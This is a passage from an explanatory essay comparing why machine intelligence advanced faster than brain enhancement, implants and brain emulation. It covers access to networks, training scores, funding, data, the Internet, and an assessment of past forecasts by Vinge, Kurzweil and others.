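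This evidence is limited because hardly anyone has seriously tried to produce a highly intelligent animal. The experimenters mostly wanted to understand memory or treat disease, and a large, determined breeding programme might have done better. But some human cases support the same conclusion. Phil Kennedy avoided American regulators by having his operation in Belize, and he gained no new ability. Stimulants have been on sale for decades, millions of people take them, and a single dose can be tested in an afternoon, but their average effect on healthy people is small.

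One reason may be that evolution has already made most of the easy improvements to humans. In 2009 Bostrom and Sandberg argued that anyone who proposes a simple enhancement should explain why it has not already evolved. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a burden when food was scarce, but not for people who now have plenty. Other enhancements have a hidden drawback, like the sensitivity to lasting pain in the Doogie mice. AI developers started with machines that could do almost nothing, so they still had many easy improvements to make.

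Regulation probably explains why so few people have implants and so few children have edited genes, but not why no one has a proven method that the rules are holding back.

### Understanding and access

Vinge thought intelligence amplification would be easier than creating machine intelligence because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. But nobody understands how those solutions work. To improve a brain, an engineer has to know which changes in its activity would help, and then make those changes in living tissue.

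Vinge saw this difficulty with high-speed links. His reasons for doubting them also apply to most other ways of improving a brain from the inside, which weakens his general claim that building on humans would be easier.

Merkle thought studying brains might be the quicker route to AI. He quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had said that AI "could take 500 years" or "be just around the corner". Given that uncertainty, brains at least offered researchers a working example to examine. But examining them was slow, and the first complete map of an adult fly's brain came out only in 2024, several years after language models began writing fluent text.

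Deep learning let AI researchers avoid both problems. They did not have to know how a person recognises a face or forms a sentence. With enough examples and a score for each attempt, training produced networks that could do these tasks, using methods that researchers still only partly understand.

AI developers also lack an understanding of the systems they are trying to improve, so that alone can't explain the difference between the two fields. But they have complete access to those systems. They can read and change every connection in an artificial network, save a copy before an experiment and restore it afterwards. No one can read or set the strengths of all the synapses in a living brain, or restore the brain from a saved copy.

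The usefulness of a score also explains why some brain implants work well and others hardly work at all. Researchers training a speech implant show the user a sentence, so they know what the decoder should produce. A neural network can then learn to match brain activity to words without any theory of how the brain plans speech. A device for better reasoning has no such target, because nobody can say which pattern of spikes would have been a better thought. Hampson's group avoided this problem by copying the activity from trials in which the patient had remembered correctly. This can help patients reach their own best performance more often, but it doesn't show researchers how to improve on that best.

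Embryo selection, the biological route closest to a product for healthy customers, also fits this explanation, because polygenic scores rely on statistical patterns and do not require knowing what each gene does.

Whether brain data would have made AI better is still an open question. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* includes a small simulation relevant to it. Image-recognition networks make odd mistakes when someone slightly changes a picture to fool them, while people usually don't notice the change. The researchers trained one network to resist such changes and used it as a stand-in for a brain. They then trained other networks on a small set of examples and tried to fool them with altered pictures.

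| How the network learned | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|
| From the right answers only | 45% |
| From the right answers and the stand-in's internal activity | 62% |
| From doctored examples, with no brain data | 68% |

Copying the "brain" helped a great deal, but ordinary engineering helped more. Using both methods together added at most one percentage point, and by the paper's estimate, developers could get a similar gain by roughly doubling their compute. At the current rate of growth, a doubling takes about five months.

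The test used very simple artificial data, and the stand-in gave perfect readings of its activity. In a second test with small photographs, the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the readings became noisier, and real neural recordings are noisy. The researchers still hope that a better understanding of the brain will inspire new training methods. *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017) similarly predicted that growing knowledge of the brain would help produce a new generation of algorithms. Google introduced the transformer that same year, without drawing on new brain recordings.

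### Money and markets

AI now receives far more money than brain technology. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. BCI companies raised just over $1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the ratio is several hundred to one. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers buildings and equipment and the second covers investment in companies, but no adjustment would close the gap.

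Large investment in deep learning came after its breakthrough, which happened while public funders were making their biggest investments in brain research. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 image-recognition contest with two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. A few months later, the European Union chose the Human Brain Project for one of its largest research programmes, and in April 2013 the US government announced its BRAIN Initiative with about $100 million for the first year.

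This comparison gives AI researchers slightly too much credit. The graphics cards they used were cheap because video game players had paid for decades of chip development. Neuroscientists benefited from the same chip industry, but they had no mass market for electrodes that could go into a brain.

Higher spending widened the gap after 2012. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in compute, so spending accounts for most of the increase. With a constant budget, compute would have doubled every 1.7 years instead of every five months. Even the slower rate is about three times as fast as the growth in electrode recordings.

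Medicine as a whole is not short of funds. Drug companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research, much of it on the brain, but they have not found a pill that makes healthy people reason much better. More money would still have helped some brain research, especially in a field as small as brain emulation.

AI companies could also earn money from unreliable products. A chatbot that makes mistakes can still help somebody write a letter, and serving another customer costs very little. Brain implants need a surgeon for every customer, and mistakes by the device are a reason not to have the surgery. Vinge wrote that the economic, military and even artistic advantage of every advance in automation was "so compelling" that no ban would hold. Competition has not driven implants or genetic enhancement in a comparable way. A firm that buys better software keeps the benefit, but if it paid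 for an employee's brain implant, it would lose the benefit when the employee left.

### Training data

Language models learned from text that people had already written and put online. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion word fragments. Most of this text was cheap to collect, and people could read and check it.

Brain data is scarce by comparison. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* counted about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in free public archives. The largest share by recording time comes from epilepsy patients, whose electrodes mostly pick up the combined activity of many cells. For single neurons in animals, the archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). Recording every neuron in one human brain would produce that much in about a seventh of a second.

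The ten largest datasets also supply more than 94% of those neuron-hours, and most of them come from mice and zebrafish. A model trained on them learns a lot about a few laboratories' experiments. The recordings are also harder to interpret than written sentences, because nobody can look at a minute of spikes and say what the animal was thinking.

Genetics had the data that neuroscience lacked. DNA is written in four letters, machines can read it from a little saliva, and millions of people had already reported in medical surveys how long they stayed at school. That helps to explain why the gene catalogue and the embryo scores arrived while memory implants remained experimental.

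### AI as a tool for brain science

In the 1990s, Bostrom expected brain science to supply the design for AI, and Hanson thought uploads might come before human-level AI. Merkle thought computing and brain science could help each other. He saw "a certain recursive attractiveness" in using computer vision to study natural vision, which might then lead to better computer vision. So far, most of the help has gone from computing to brain science.

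Machine intelligence's faster advance began with hardware. *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* points out that instruments for recording thousands of neurons owe much to the miniaturisation of chips. A Neuropixels probe is itself a silicon chip with built-in amplifiers and switches.

The effect of AI is easiest to see in implants that decode speech. The man in the study by Card and colleagues has less than three times as many electrodes as Matthew Nagle had in 2004, and the electrodes' basic design dates from around 1990. Yet he can write whole sentences, while Nagle could only move a cursor unsteadily. Some of the improvement came from recording in a brain area that controls speech, and much of the rest came from the neural network and language model that decode the signals.

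AI now also does most of the tracing in brain maps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods have cut important kinds of error at least tenfold. They think proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging it, which makes a complete reconstruction at that size affordable. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. Other AI software can compress the images by up to 128 times.

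Neuroscientists have borrowed the design of language models to build models that predict the next moment of brain activity from earlier activity, much as a language model predicts the next word. Like language models, these brain models improve with more data, so the shortage of recordings limits them.

Biologists in general are using the same tools. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An acknowledgement may mean only that a chatbot tidied the English, so the figure measures how widely the tools are used, not how much they speed up research.

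People have also moved between the fields. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Dongjin Seo, now president of Neuralink, were among the co-authors of *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*.

### Hindsight and small samples

Explanations are easy to find once something has happened. If uploading had come first, people would now say it was inevitable because the brain was a finished design that engineers only had to copy. A fair way to test an explanation is to apply it to cases it was not devised to explain.

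Household robots still can't do ordinary housework, even though their makers have the same chips as chatbot companies and no biology to contend with. The data explanation accounts for this, because people have put trillions of words online but few detailed records of how their hands move. The trial cycle also helps explain it, since physical robots have to be tested in real time. The limited use of virtual reality is harder to explain. Meta has lost tens of billions of dollars on it, development cycles are short, and the technology works, but most people don't want to wear a headset for long. None of the explanations for AI's lead covers a lack of demand, which could also hold back implants for healthy people.

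The scores are weak evidence that machine intelligence advanced faster. If the five on-time verdicts were scattered at random over the twenty claims, three or more would fall on the five machine claims about 7% of the time. Even that calculation assumes the claims are independent, but three men made all five machine claims, and two of the three successes are about computer speed and depend on Moravec's low estimate of the brain's power. The case for a real difference therefore rests mainly on the growth rates and experiments, which don't depend on the forecasts.

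Forecasters who expected computing to advance quickly were not always accurate either. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku, who relied on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology, an accuracy score of 3%.

### Kurzweil on software and biology

Some readers of Kurzweil think he overestimated how fast hardware and biology would change but did fairly well on software. His forecasts for 2019 give this view some support. Armstrong's volunteers gave a statement about encryption and privacy the second-best accuracy score of all 105, an average of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Most of the five statements that everyone marked false depended on wearable equipment.

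| Kind of forecast for 2019 | Right by 2019 | Wrong in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Strong encryption alongside databases that track people's movements | Live captions in glasses for deaf people, which came a few years late |
| Hardware | None of these | Circuits made of carbon nanotubes, a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain, fully convincing artificial touch |
| Biology and medicine | Hearing implants for many deaf people | Life expectancy above 100, paraplegics routinely walking with nerve stimulation |

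These eight well-known examples are not a fair sample of Kurzweil's 105 statements, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also looks more like a divide between software and physical things than between software and biology. The hardware misses were large. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, found that an Apple computer costing over $10,000 was about a thousand times slower than he had forecast for a personal computer. American life expectancy was about 79.

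### The luck of the Internet

Language models learned largely from text on the Internet, which was built for other purposes. If people had kept their letters, arguments and encyclopedias on paper, the models would have had far less to learn from, and a forecaster in 1998 who expected machines to hold a conversation before 2030 might well have been wrong.

Luck of this kind explains only part of the progress. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. Deep learning would probably still have mastered games and some kinds of science without online text. Language models now also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, but they first learned language and mathematics from text, so this progress also depended on the Internet.

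Vinge's forecast held up better than most. He had listed the Internet among projects for amplifying human intelligence, and it did make people better informed, as he hoped. What they wrote on it also became the main training material for language models.
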